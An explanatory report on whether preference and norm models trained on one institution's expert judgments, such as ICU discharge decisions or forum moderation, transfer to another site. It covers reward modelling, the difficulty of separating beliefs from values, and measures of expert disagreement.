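# Transferring preferences and norms learned at one institution to other sites

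## What a model learns from one organisation's experts, and what it means for this to transfer

Some organisations train machine-learning models on records of their experts' decisions, such as hospital consultants' decisions about which patients may leave intensive care, or forum moderators' decisions to remove posts. A model trained this way can advise on new cases, and another hospital or forum may want to use it too. But the records reflect the organisation's values, its local rules and its experts' inconsistencies as well as their knowledge of the facts, and a model trained only to match the records learns all of these. Whether it is fit for use elsewhere depends on how much of what it learned also applies there.

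In this report, a judgment is an expert's recorded answer on a particular case, such as "discharge" or "response A is better", and a label is a judgment used as a training example. The source site is the institution whose experts supplied the judgments. The target site is the place where someone intends to use the model. It can be the same institution at a later time, since hospitals and forums change their rules.

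### Copying decisions and fitting a reward model

The direct way to train a model on experts' judgments is to adjust it until its answers to the same cases match theirs. McWilliams, Lawson and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a decision support tool for intensive care discharge*, did something close to this with 1,870 patients from the Bristol Royal Infirmary and 7,592 from MIMIC-III, an American research database. Both sets of records include a "callout", the time when clinicians declared the patient ready to leave intensive care. The researchers labelled a patient "ready" at callout only if that patient later left hospital alive without returning to intensive care. They labelled patients who died or came back "not ready", along with patients sampled three to eight days before callout. The labels are therefore clinicians' judgments corrected with hindsight, so a model trained on them does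 not simply copy the clinicians. The classifiers worked about equally well on both groups of patients, but they had trained on both, so this does not show how well they would work at a third hospital.

The other way is to ask experts for comparisons. Hospital staff might see two discharge plans for one patient and pick the better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the statistics behind this method, note that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. From the comparisons, developers train a reward model, which scores how good a response is, and they can then train a language model to produce responses that score highly. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

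P(a ≻ b | x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

Here x is the case or prompt, a and b are two candidate responses, and the left-hand side is the probability that the labeller picks a over b. The reward r(x, a) is the score of response a in case x. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and two points about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

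Only differences in score matter in this formula. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a given prompt changes none of the probabilities, so comparisons cannot reveal an absolute level of quality, as Liu and colleagues explain. A score of 4 from one hospital's reward model therefore need not mean the same thing as a 4 from another's.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the formula also assumes that preferences are transitive, a single number captures them, only the difference between two rewards counts, and the labeller's identity has no effect. It adds that these assumptions often fail in practice. If one reward model is fitted to twelve consultants who hold different views, the formula treats their disagreements as one person's inconsistency. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the score represents whatever aspects of the response the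 labellers were using, on the cases they happened to see.

Who those labellers are makes a measurable difference. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three physicians judge each of 7,034 pairs of answers to medical questions on which ordinary users had already stated a choice. The physicians matched the users' choices only 60 to 64% of the time. They were unanimous on 55.2% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest, so any two of them agreed about 70% of the time on average. The researchers then used the majority vote as the label. This is reasonable, but it gives a pair that divided the physicians the same kind of label as a pair on which they all agreed.

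### Judgment, preference and norm

A judgment is what the expert recorded. It may reflect a preference, meaning how someone ranks possible outcomes or actions, or a norm, meaning a standard, written or unwritten, shared within an institution about what ought to be done. Suppose a consultant records "keep in intensive care" for a patient who came off the ventilator this morning. The consultant would prefer to send the patient to the ward, because the bed is needed and the patient looks well, but follows the unit's norm of not discharging anyone within a day of coming off a ventilator. A consultant who was simply cautious would record the same judgment in a unit without that norm.

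Real charts have the same ambiguity. *Exploring timely and safe discharge from ICU* (Wu, Shirley and colleagues, 2025) compared a discharge model at the Cleveland Clinic with the decisions of its physicians, and had the charts reviewed where the two disagreed. Of 307 such patient-days, the reviewers attributed 28 to the "physician comfort zone", including seven in which the patient had been off the ventilator for less than 24 hours. That category could reflect either a habit of certain doctors or an unwritten rule of the unit. A newcomer can't count on finding such a rule in a handbook. In an international survey, *The current state of intensive care unit discharge practices* (Hiller, Burisch and colleagues, 2024), 56% of the 85 people who answered the question said that their unit had no specific criteria for discharge to a lower level of care.

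Content moderation is an example from outside medicine. A moderator may find a joke funny (a preference) but delete it because the forum does not allow jokes in serious threads (a norm). In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) trained a separate classifier on past removals in each of 97 communities on the discussion site Reddit. They found that communities that share a rule such as "Be civil" enforce it differently. A model trained on a community's own removals scored 0.81 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed removals and wrong ones. The written rules were of little help in predicting removals. ChatGPT scored 0.70 when the prompt named the community and 0.68 when it also included the official rules. Part of the reason is that ChatGPT already recognises most kinds of violation without being told the rules. Kim and colleagues also conclude that one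 often cannot infer moderators' actual criteria from the text of the more specific rules.

The researchers also generated 50 harmless comments containing the word "mod", short for moderator, and 16 of 60 classifiers marked every one for removal. Some communities do remove nearly all comments that mention moderators, so these classifiers may have learned a strict unwritten rule. They may equally have learned to flag a word that tends to appear in complaints, which would not be a norm. In either case, a classifier that reproduces past decisions is accurate as long as the community stays the same. The difference begins to matter only when someone uses the classifier elsewhere.

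Experts' labels also depend on how the question is worded. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) asked one group of people whether an item had certain features, such as whether a school meal was high in sugar. They asked another group whether the item broke a rule forbidding exactly those features. For meals and for pets, the second group found violations 15 to 20 percentage points less often than the first group's answers implied. A site that collected its labels as factual descriptions therefore cannot assume they show how its own people would apply the rule.

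Reward modelling tends to lose these distinctions because it treats every comparison as a preference. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that this conflates a judgment made under one norm with what the person prefers all things considered. They argue that developers should align AI systems with the standards appropriate to each system's role. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) adds that preference models capture what people chose but not why, so a reasoned disagreement about norms looks like a difference in taste. Leaving out the reasons makes transfer harder. If Hospital B knew that a choice at Hospital A followed from a rule about ventilators, it could check whether it has the same rule, but a score alone doesn't show which rule was behind the choice.

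### Hospital A and Hospital B

This report uses one invented case from here on. Hospital A has trained a model on its consultants' decisions about which patients may leave intensive care. The consultants keep a patient if the risk of death or return to intensive care within 48 hours is 5% or more. Hospital B, which is short of beds, wants to use the model, but it keeps patients only if that risk is 10% or more. Each percentage is a decision threshold, the level of risk at which a decision-maker switches from one action to the other. It reflects how the hospital weighs a bad discharge against an occupied bed.

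The set-up is close to practice. Forty-eight hours is the conventional window, as McWilliams and colleagues note, and *Variation in rates of ICU readmissions and post-ICU in-hospital mortality* uses it to compare readmissions across 82 Dutch units. In Wu and colleagues' main patient group, 5.5% died or returned within that time, so thresholds of 5% and 10% are plausible. Bed availability also matters in practice. Respondents to Hiller and colleagues' survey named it among the organisational factors that most often enter the decision. *The implications of intensive care unit capacity strain* cites a study in which patients had shorter stays when the unit was busier, and slightly higher odds of readmission if they left at those times.

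Suppose A's consultants estimate every risk correctly and always follow their rule, and the model copies them perfectly. Hospital A would keep a patient with a 7% risk, and Hospital B would discharge them. The model advises "keep", which breaks B's rule. A's records contain no mistakes for B to find, and more data from A would only lead to the same advice. The label "keep" also doesn't show how high the risk was, since it is the same for a patient at 7% and a patient at 70%.

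How often this happens depends on how many of B's patients fall between 5% and 10%, the only range where the two rules disagree. If these patients make up 15% of the cases that B reviews, the model will agree with a faithful application of B's rule 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues found almost the same rate of agreement between their model and physicians at the same institution, 84.5% of 1,986 patient-days. An overall agreement rate therefore cannot, by itself, distinguish a clash of norms from ordinary disagreement within one hospital.

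### Three questions inside "does it transfer?"

When Hospital B asks whether the model transfers, it may be asking whether the model predicts what B's own consultants would say, whether the model's advice serves B's aims, or whether B's norms ought to prevail. The first two questions can have different answers if B's consultants misjudge risk. In the table, B's aims are those that its 10% rule expresses, and the model still copies A perfectly.

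| Patient's actual risk | Risk as B's consultants estimate it | Model's advice | B's consultants decide | B's rule, correctly applied | Predicts B's experts? | Serves B's aims? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | discharge | discharge | discharge | yes | yes |
| 7% | 7% | keep | discharge | discharge | no | no |
| 7% | 12% | keep | keep | discharge | yes | no |
| 12% | 8% | keep | discharge | keep | no | yes |

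In the third row, the model matches the local experts because A's caution and B's overestimate happen to lead to the same decision, and the patient occupies a bed that B wanted to free. In the last row, the model is right by B's own standard, but a trial that counted only agreement would score the row as a failure because the model contradicts B's consultants.

Prediction is the easiest of the three to test. In *MoMoE*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2025) trained moderation models on seven Reddit communities and tested them on 30 others. The best combination of models specialised by community reached an F1 score of 0.72, against 0.67 for models specialised by type of violation, but its results varied more across communities. Both scores measure how well the models matched local moderators' removals, not whether those removals were good for the community.

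Even prediction can fail because of how the source collected its data. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) used data in which comparisons for helpfulness came from requests for assistance, and comparisons for harmlessness came from attempts to provoke bad behaviour. They trained reward models that received the objective as an input, then tested them on swapped combinations, such as helpfulness judged on a provocative prompt. Accuracy fell to just under 55%, where guessing would give 50%. It rose when the training data included more of the swapped combinations. Hospital A's records have an extreme form of the same weakness. A's consultants decided every case under the 5% rule, so the records don't show what anyone would do with those patients under a different rule.

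Serving B's aims takes more than prediction, because somebody has to say what the aims are. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the probability of an outcome from its utility, the value that someone attaches to it. In one example, a doctor is considering hormone treatment for a 14-year-old boy who is short but has no clear growth-hormone deficiency. The doctor may weigh rare side effects against little or no gain in height, the boy may think two centimetres worth the injections, and the insurer may disagree with both. They could disagree in this way even if they all accepted the same probabilities. Similarly, "B's aims" may turn out to be those of its managers, its consultants or its patients.

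No comparison with B's records can answer the third question. For the patient at 7%, the model fails on both of the other counts, but "keep" was still the better advice if the 10% rule exposes patients to a danger that the hospital has no right to impose. If the rule is a fair way to make room for sicker people, A's caution does harm at B. The question would remain open even if a model trained on B's own consultants predicted them perfectly and followed the rule exactly.

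The work that follows starts by separating the beliefs about risk in the labels from the values, then measures how much Hospital A's consultants disagree with each other. The next step is to write down how the two hospitals differ and work out from this what carries over. Hospital B then tests the model on its own patients, looks for the causes of any disagreements, and adapts the model where its norms differ from A's. Finally, someone has to decide whose norms should govern.

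## Separating factual beliefs from values in the experts' labels

Hospital B may want to adopt the beliefs about risk in Hospital A's labels without the values, so it must first find out whether it can separate the two.

### Where a threshold comes from

Let p be the probability that a patient who leaves now will die or return to intensive care within 48 hours. Let L be the loss from such a bad discharge and c the cost of keeping the bed occupied, in the same units. Suppose that keeping the patient prevents the loss. Discharge then has an expected loss of p × L, while keeping the patient costs c whatever happens. A consultant who wants the smaller loss discharges the patient if

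p × L < c, or equivalently p < c/L

The decision threshold is therefore t = c/L. At Hospital A, a bad discharge counts as 20 times as bad as keeping the bed occupied, so L = 20, c = 1 and t = 5%. Beds are scarce at Hospital B, so a patient who stays may keep out somebody sicker. If this doubles c to 2 while L stays at 20, the threshold rises to 10%. The two hospitals can therefore have different thresholds even if their staff consider a bad discharge equally bad.

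Setting L = 10 and c = 1 also gives 10%, because only the ratio matters, so the rule alone doesn't show whether B has fewer beds or a different view of bad discharges. The value of c is also partly a matter of fact, since it depends on how many patients are waiting and how ill they are. If another day in intensive care would prevent only some of the harm, L should count only that part.

### Why decisions do not reveal beliefs and thresholds separately

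Suppose one consultant at Hospital A estimates every risk correctly and uses a threshold of 5%. A colleague estimates every risk at twice its true value and uses a threshold of 10%. The table shows what each decides now and what each would decide if Hospital B hired them and told them to use its 10% threshold.

| Actual risk | Accurate consultant at A (5%) | Doubling consultant at A (10%) | Accurate consultant under B's rule | Doubling consultant under B's rule |
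|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | estimates 3%, discharges | estimates 6%, discharges | discharges | discharges |
| 7% | estimates 7%, keeps | estimates 14%, keeps | discharges | keeps |
| 12% | estimates 12%, keeps | estimates 24%, keeps | keeps | keeps |

At Hospital A, the two consultants would make the same decision for every possible patient, so no quantity of records would distinguish them. A consultant who multiplies every actual risk p by k discharges a patient if k × p × L < c. The exaggeration k and the loss L appear only as a product, so doubling the risks with L = 10 has the same effect as estimating them correctly with L = 20. Watching the consultants during a bed shortage would not help either, because if c doubled, both would begin to discharge patients with actual risks of up to 10%.

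The difference matters if Hospital B wants more than a copy of A's decisions. Suppose B asks A's consultants for risk estimates and applies its own rule to them. The accurate consultant's estimates lead to the right decisions, but the doubling consultant's lead B to wrongly keep the patient with a 7% risk. To adapt A's decisions, B would need to reset the threshold in the first case and correct the risk estimates in the second. The reason for the disagreement also affects whose norms should prevail. If A keeps patients at 7% because its staff consider a bad discharge very serious, B has some reason to reconsider its own rule. It has no such reason if A's staff merely overestimate the danger. A model trained only on "keep" and "discharge" gives the same advice in both cases, so B cannot use it to find out which explanation is correct.

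### The general result on inferring preferences from behaviour

The same difficulty arises in inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer a person's goals from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide the explanation of behaviour into two parts. A reward function R describes what the person wants. A planner f turns those wants into a policy π, which specifies an action for every situation. The planner includes all the person's biases and false beliefs. An explanation fits the behaviour if f(R) = π.

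The observer already knows the entire policy π and how the environment works, but assumes nothing about the planner. Every reward function R then fits every policy, because the planner could be one that ignores R and always produces π. With a suitable planner, a consultant's record would fit a wish to save patients, a wish to harm them, or no wishes at all.

This can lead to bad outcomes for anyone who acts on the inferred reward. Armstrong and Mindermann define regret as the difference in value between the best policy and the policy followed, both judged by the person's true reward function. They conclude from an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy the observer adopts, its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under some reward function that remains possible.

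One might hope to escape by preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do elsewhere. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing. They then build three absurd explanations out of the policy itself:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner simply follows the policy.
- The person wants only to take whatever action the policy prescribes, and the planner picks the most rewarding action at each step.
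- The person wants to avoid those actions, and the planner picks the least rewarding action at each step.

Each of these absurd explanations is close to the simplest available, because it needs only a few lines of code beyond the policy, and any explanation that fits must also generate the policy. In a talk on the result, Armstrong gave "humans are fully rational" as an example of the simplest explanations. Reversing the signs of both parts of a sensible explanation also adds almost nothing to its length. This turns someone who wants patients to live and chooses fairly well into someone who wants them to die and chooses badly to the same degree.

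These steps have been proved, assuming a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The claim that a sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones is only a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that describing human biases precisely takes a lot of information, that people from different cultures disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple way to derive preferences from behaviour.

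This does not quite establish the conjecture. A sensible explanation may be very long and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, because the behaviour comes from a complicated brain. The argument also seems to apply to physics, where one could "explain" the history of the universe by putting all of it into the initial conditions and adding laws that do nothing. Few people conclude that simplicity is useless for finding physical laws. Neither objection rules out the sign reversal, but the single assumption that consultants want patients to live does, and no hospital would dispute it. The remaining question is one of degree, since L = 10 with doubled risk estimates and L = 20 with accurate ones are both sane explanations of a consultant's record. Simplicity gives little reason to prefer either, because the difference in beliefs is so easy to describe.

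Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which observation alone cannot supply. People often agree when they judge one another's motives, so they must share some of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of them, with enough data, would be sufficient.

Knowing that a person has a particular bias can even make their preferences easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person near a hole could try for either of two rewards. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their choice doesn't reveal which they prefer. An optimist mistakenly takes the chance and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism can infer their preference.

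### Further data that Hospital B can ask for

Recorded outcomes are the obvious addition to the labels, because we can use them to estimate the actual risk at which consultants switch from discharging patients to keeping them in intensive care. If the riskiest patients whom A's consultants discharge return or die at a rate just under 5%, the consultants switch at an actual risk of about 5%. But this is true of both consultants in the table, so outcomes alone can't distinguish them. To treat 5% as a consultant's threshold, we must also assume that the consultant believed the actual risks. The outcomes that would help most are also missing, because when a patient stays in intensive care and recovers, we don't learn what would have happened on the ward.

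Asking experts to state probabilities can partly separate their factual beliefs from their values. Hospital A could ask its consultants to write down each patient's risk before deciding. If patients given a 10% risk go on to return or die 5% of the time, the consultants are stating twice the actual risk. Their threshold is the stated risk at which they switch from sending patients home to keeping them. This works only if the consultants base their decisions on the risks they write down. A consultant who has already decided to keep a patient may write a higher number to justify it. Balagopalan and colleagues found that people answer a factual question differently from a question about a rule, which is another reason to ask for the risk separately from the decision.

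A more direct test would be to give the consultants a reliable risk score. The consultant who estimates risk accurately would make the same decisions as before. The one who doubles it would, if persuaded by the score, start to discharge patients with risks between 5% and 10%.

Random assignment of cases also helps. If a rota decides which consultant sees which patient, each consultant sees much the same mixture of patients over time, so differences in their discharge rates come from the consultants themselves. Those differences could reflect the consultants' values or their ability to judge risk, and economists have made progress in separating the two by also using data on patients' outcomes.

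### Skill and preference among radiologists

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied radiologists who read chest X-rays for pneumonia in US Veterans Health Administration hospitals. Within a hospital, X-rays are assigned almost at random among the radiologists on duty. The economists counted a case as missed if a patient the radiologist had not diagnosed received a pneumonia diagnosis within ten days. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%.

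Chan, Gentzkow and Yu found that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also tended to miss more cases. If the radiologists were equally skilled and differed only in their thresholds, those who diagnosed it more often would miss fewer. Some radiologists must therefore be worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

The economists built a model in which each radiologist sees an imperfect signal of the patient's condition and diagnoses pneumonia when the signal passes a threshold. Skill is how closely the signal follows the patient's true condition. They estimate that differences in skill explain 39% of the variation in diagnosis decisions. The radiologists also treated a missed case as worse than a false alarm. In the model, this leads less skilled radiologists to choose lower thresholds, because someone who cannot reliably tell who has pneumonia has good reason to err on the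 side of treatment.

This makes Hospital A's records harder to interpret. Suppose some of A's consultants keep more patients in hospital because they find risk hard to judge. Their caution depends partly on what they know, even if they weigh the harm of a bad discharge as everyone else does. A model that estimated risk better than they do would need less caution.

The split between skill and preference depends on the model's assumptions as well as on the rota. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, points out that models of this kind assume a particular mathematical form for the information doctors have. They also assume that doctors weigh the two kinds of error in the same way for every patient. The opposite pattern in the raw figures depends less on these assumptions than the 39% does.

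### A test for prediction mistakes

Rambachan's method relies on weaker assumptions. It allows decision-makers to have any private information, such as a bedside impression, and to differ in how they weigh errors. Rambachan then checks whether any combination of values and private information could make a decision-maker's choices consistent with accurate beliefs. If none could, the decision-maker is making systematic prediction mistakes.

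Without further assumptions, the test can almost never find a mistake. If every recorded characteristic of a patient may affect how much the consultant minds a bad discharge, the researcher can nearly always explain odd decisions by assuming a different threshold for each kind of patient. If the missing outcomes can take any value, the researcher can suppose that the consultant knew exactly which patients would do badly. The researcher therefore has to name some characteristics that affect the risk but not the consultant's values, and put limits on the missing outcomes.

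When patients are assigned to consultants at random, the results can be used to calculate the largest possible share of bad risks among the patients a consultant keeps. Suppose that a rota randomly sends 100 patients of the same kind to each of two consultants, and ignore chance differences between the groups. The lenient consultant discharges 98, of whom two return. Even if both patients who stayed would also have done badly, at most four in 100 patients of this kind are bad risks. The strict consultant discharges 60 of the other 100, and one returns. That leaves at most three bad risks among the 40 patients the strict consultant kept, or 7.5%.

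Suppose the strict consultant also discharges patients of a second kind, and 10% of them return. This consultant has sent home a riskier group while keeping a safer one. If a bad discharge matters equally in both groups, no threshold can explain these decisions, because giving some of the first group's beds to the second would have prevented more harm without using more beds. Rambachan proves that, for a broad class of values, when there are no such misrankings, some threshold and some private information can explain all of the decision-maker's choices.

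Rambachan applied the test to judges in New York City, who decide whether to release defendants before trial. By law, they are supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court, and the courts assign judges to cases nearly at random within each courtroom and shift. The main sample had 569,256 cases from 2008 to 2013. The test covered the 25 judges with the most cases, each of whom had heard at least 5,000. To keep the number of comparisons manageable, Rambachan trained a model on defendants released by other judges and sorted the cases into ten levels of predicted risk.

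After correcting for testing many judges at once, Rambachan found that 24% of the 25 judges had misranked defendants when no characteristics could affect the judges' values, 20% when race and age could, and 32% when race and the severity of the charge could. In principle, allowing more characteristics to matter cannot raise the rate, so the 32% probably reflects how the analysis grouped the defendants. The 20% is a lower bound for these busy judges, since the test catches only mistakes that no permitted values could explain. Rambachan (2024), the journal version, reports the same bound for misconduct risk.

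The judges who failed the test responded too little to the difference between low-risk and high-risk defendants. In a simulation, letting an algorithm decide only the cases at the two extremes of risk improved the worst-case result by up to 20%, on a scale that combined failures to appear with the detention rate. Letting the algorithm decide all of these judges' cases could improve the result or make it up to 25% worse, depending on the weights given to failures to appear and detention, so those weights still had to be chosen even with better predictions.

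At Hospital B, a consultant who doubles every risk still passes the test, because doubling leaves the ranking of patients correct. Rambachan's measure of how strongly beliefs respond to risk has the same limit. In one example, the actual risks of two groups are 80% and 20%. A decision-maker who believes they are 67% and 33% gets the same score as one who believes they are 75% and 43%. The measure captures how far apart the decision-maker places the two groups, but not whether the beliefs are too high or too low overall. Hospital B would still need stated probabilities, or an experiment with a risk score, to detect a uniform exaggeration.

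### Comparisons as outcomes of a treatment

Labels for reward models raise a similar problem, because a labeller may pick an answer for several reasons at once. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat labelling like a medical trial, in which the prompt and two responses are the treatment and the labeller's choice is the outcome. Each labeller has a potential outcome for every prompt and pair of responses, which is the choice they would make if they saw it. The dataset contains only the choices for pairs they did see. Predicting the others is like predicting how a patient would have responded to a drug they never took.

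Three assumptions together make this possible:

- **Consistency:** the recorded label is the choice that this labeller makes when shown this prompt and these responses.
- **Unconfoundedness:** which prompts and responses a labeller sees is unrelated to how that labeller would judge them.
- **Positivity:** every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of appearing.

If all three hold, the share of labellers who pick a over b in the data equals the share who would pick it if the developers showed them that pair at random. Under the Bradley-Terry formula this fixes the difference between the two scores:

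r(x, a) − r(x, b) = ln(q / (1 − q))

where q is the share who pick a. This answers the question of what labellers would choose. It leaves open whether they chose a because they believed it was more accurate or because they valued something else about it, so even perfect data of this kind would not separate the two consultants in the table.

Ordinary data collection often violates the second assumption. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, some users of a chatbot are medical experts and others have no training. The same people write the prompts and rate the answers. The experts ask about niche topics and like the jargon-filled answers they receive because they want the detail. A reward model trained on these ratings may learn to score technical answers to niche questions highly. Untrained users might find such answers useless, but the data contain few of their ratings. If a hospital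 then offered the chatbot to patients, those who asked about niche topics would get answers written for experts.

Developers who know which users are experts can analyse experts and non-experts separately. If they ignore the difference, the model learns an average that may suit neither group. Separate analysis requires overlap, meaning that people in each group have some chance of rating every kind of prompt. Hospital A would have a problem with overlap if its more cautious consultants regularly took the sicker patients, since the records would not show whether "keep" came from the patient's condition or the consultant's habits.

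Positivity cannot hold literally for text, because any dataset omits almost every possible answer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that a limited number of underlying features, such as truthfulness or length, determine the score. The data then need to cover only the combinations of these features. Even this is hard to achieve when features are correlated. If nearly all of Hospital A's patients who have just come off a ventilator are also at high risk, its records contain few decisions showing how its consultants treat low-risk patients who have just come off one.

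To see how much this matters, the researchers used UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates each answer for truthfulness and for following instructions. They computed the labels by weighting truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters. They then varied how strongly the two features were correlated in the training data, and tested the reward models on new answers where one feature tended to be high when the other was low.

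| Correlation in training | Accuracy when the test data had the same correlation | Accuracy when the correlation was negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy hardly changed on familiar data, so a developer who tested the model only on answers like those in training would have little warning of the loss elsewhere. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, which makes the third row close to what a developer would get without doing anything unusual. The same formula produced the labels throughout. The models therefore did worse because the mix of answers changed, without any change in values.

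In their experiment on helpfulness and harmlessness, described earlier, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also compared the plain reward model with two other designs. The first built a common description of the text and then scored it separately for each objective. The second also penalized the common description for containing clues about the objective. Neither design was enough when the training data contained no swapped combinations of prompt and objective. When the data contained a few, the first design did clearly better than the plain model, and the second did better still.

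The models in this experiment were given each labeller's objective, which developers usually don't know. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking labellers for their reasons, using background information about them, and choosing deliberately which examples they see. Hospital A could do much the same by assigning past cases to its consultants at random, including some low-risk patients who had just come off a ventilator, and asking for a risk estimate and a reason with each decision.

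## Measuring disagreement among the experts at the source

The invented consultants at Hospital A all follow a 5% rule, but real consultants in one unit may not share a rule. If half of them kept patients whose risk was at least 5% and the other half used 10%, Hospital B could not treat either figure as the norm behind the labels. Hospital A can check by giving several consultants the same cases and measuring how much their judgments differ (inter-rater disagreement). It then has to determine whether the differences reflect inconsistency or a second norm.

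### Cohen's and Fleiss' kappa

The simplest measure is the share of cases on which two experts agree, but some agreement comes from chance. Two consultants who each discharged a random 90% of patients would agree about 82% of them. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Here Po is the observed share of agreement, and Pe is the share to expect if the two experts' answers were unrelated. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means worse. Suppose two consultants at Hospital A judge the same 100 patients:

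| | Second consultant discharges | Second consultant keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First consultant discharges | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| First consultant keeps | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The consultants agree on 40 + 30 = 70 patients. By chance, both would discharge 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of patients and both would keep 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, so Pe is 50%. Kappa is then (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4, so their agreement is 40% of the way from chance to perfect.

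Fleiss' kappa extends Cohen's kappa from two raters to any fixed number (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025, *Measuring agreement among several raters*). It uses the share of rater pairs that agree on each case. If eight of eleven consultants would discharge a patient and three would not, 28 + 3 = 31 of the 55 possible pairs agree, or 56%. Po is the average of this share over all cases. Pe is the sum of the squares of each answer's share of all the answers. In the table, 110 of the 200 answers are "discharge", so Pe is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.39. This is slightly lower than Cohen's kappa because Fleiss' kappa ignores which consultant gave which answer.

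### When one answer is rare

Kappa can be low even when two experts agree on most cases. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two examiners who looked at dogs' eyes to decide whether the dogs should breed. For the left eyes of 60 dogs, the examiners agreed 53 times (88%), both saying yes to 52 eyes and no to one. Kappa was only 0.18, because examiners who say yes so often would agree 86% of the time by chance. The researchers then altered the data so that the 53 agreements were 27 yeses and 26 noes. Agreement stayed at 88%, but kappa rose to 0.77.

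*Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* repeats a common complaint that kappa gives experts no credit here for skill. Both may say yes to most cases because they correctly see that most cases deserve a yes. The complaint is fair, but the examiners did have trouble agreeing on which eyes to reject. At least one examiner rejected each of eight left eyes, and both rejected only one of them.

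Kowalska and colleagues therefore suggest reporting agreement separately for each answer. The formula is 2a / (2a + b + c), where a is the number of cases in which both experts gave that answer, and b and c are the numbers in which only the first or only the second expert did. Agreement is 94% for yes and 22% for no. They also describe an adjusted kappa, 2Po − 1, which removes the effect of an answer being rare. It is 0.77 for both the real and the altered data, so it does not reflect the low agreement on no.

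Kappa thus depends on the cases as well as the experts. The same consultants would get a different kappa on patients who are mostly too ill to leave than on an even mix of patients who can leave and patients who can't. Hospital B should compare its kappa with A's only if both sets of consultants have judged the same patients, and it should ask A for the full table of counts.

### Telling noise from a second norm

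A kappa of 0.4 doesn't show why the consultants disagree. Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise*, which they wrote with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, use the word noise for unwanted variation between judgments that ought to be the same. They give the example of criminal sentences that averaged seven years, where two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. They divide noise into three kinds:

- Level noise is a difference between people's averages, as when one consultant keeps more patients than another overall.
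- Pattern noise is a difference in how people respond to particular cases. One consultant may be strict about patients just off a ventilator, and another about the elderly.
- Occasion noise is variation within one person, who may judge the same case differently when tired or in a hurry.

*Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024) states that the square of total noise equals the square of level noise plus the square of pattern noise. Occasion noise counts as part of pattern noise. If consultants' risk estimates vary by 3 percentage points because of level noise and by 4 because of pattern noise, the total noise is 5 points.

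The word "unwanted" is a problem for Hospital B. Sibony and Sunstein say that pattern noise reflects people's values, preferences and tastes. A consultant's strictness about ventilators counts as noise if the hospital wants one answer from everybody, but it may also be a norm that some of the staff hold for good reasons. Level noise may also reflect a norm, since it could come from a different threshold. Only occasion noise is clearly not a norm, because someone who answers differently on identical facts isn't following a rule.

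Hospital A can measure occasion noise by giving consultants the same cases again some weeks later. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that two consultants would discharge a given patient if each judged the case afresh. A consultant whose probability is q has a 2q(1 − q) chance of giving two different answers. If we average this chance over the two consultants and subtract it from the chance that they disagree with each other, we get (q₁ − q₂)². Consultants who contradict each other no more often than they contradict themselves therefore show no sign of different norms. If they disagree with each other on 30% of patients and with themselves on 12%, stable differences account for the other 18 percentage points.

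This assumes the experts don't remember their earlier answers. The repeated cases must also state the same bed availability, since the threshold depends on it.

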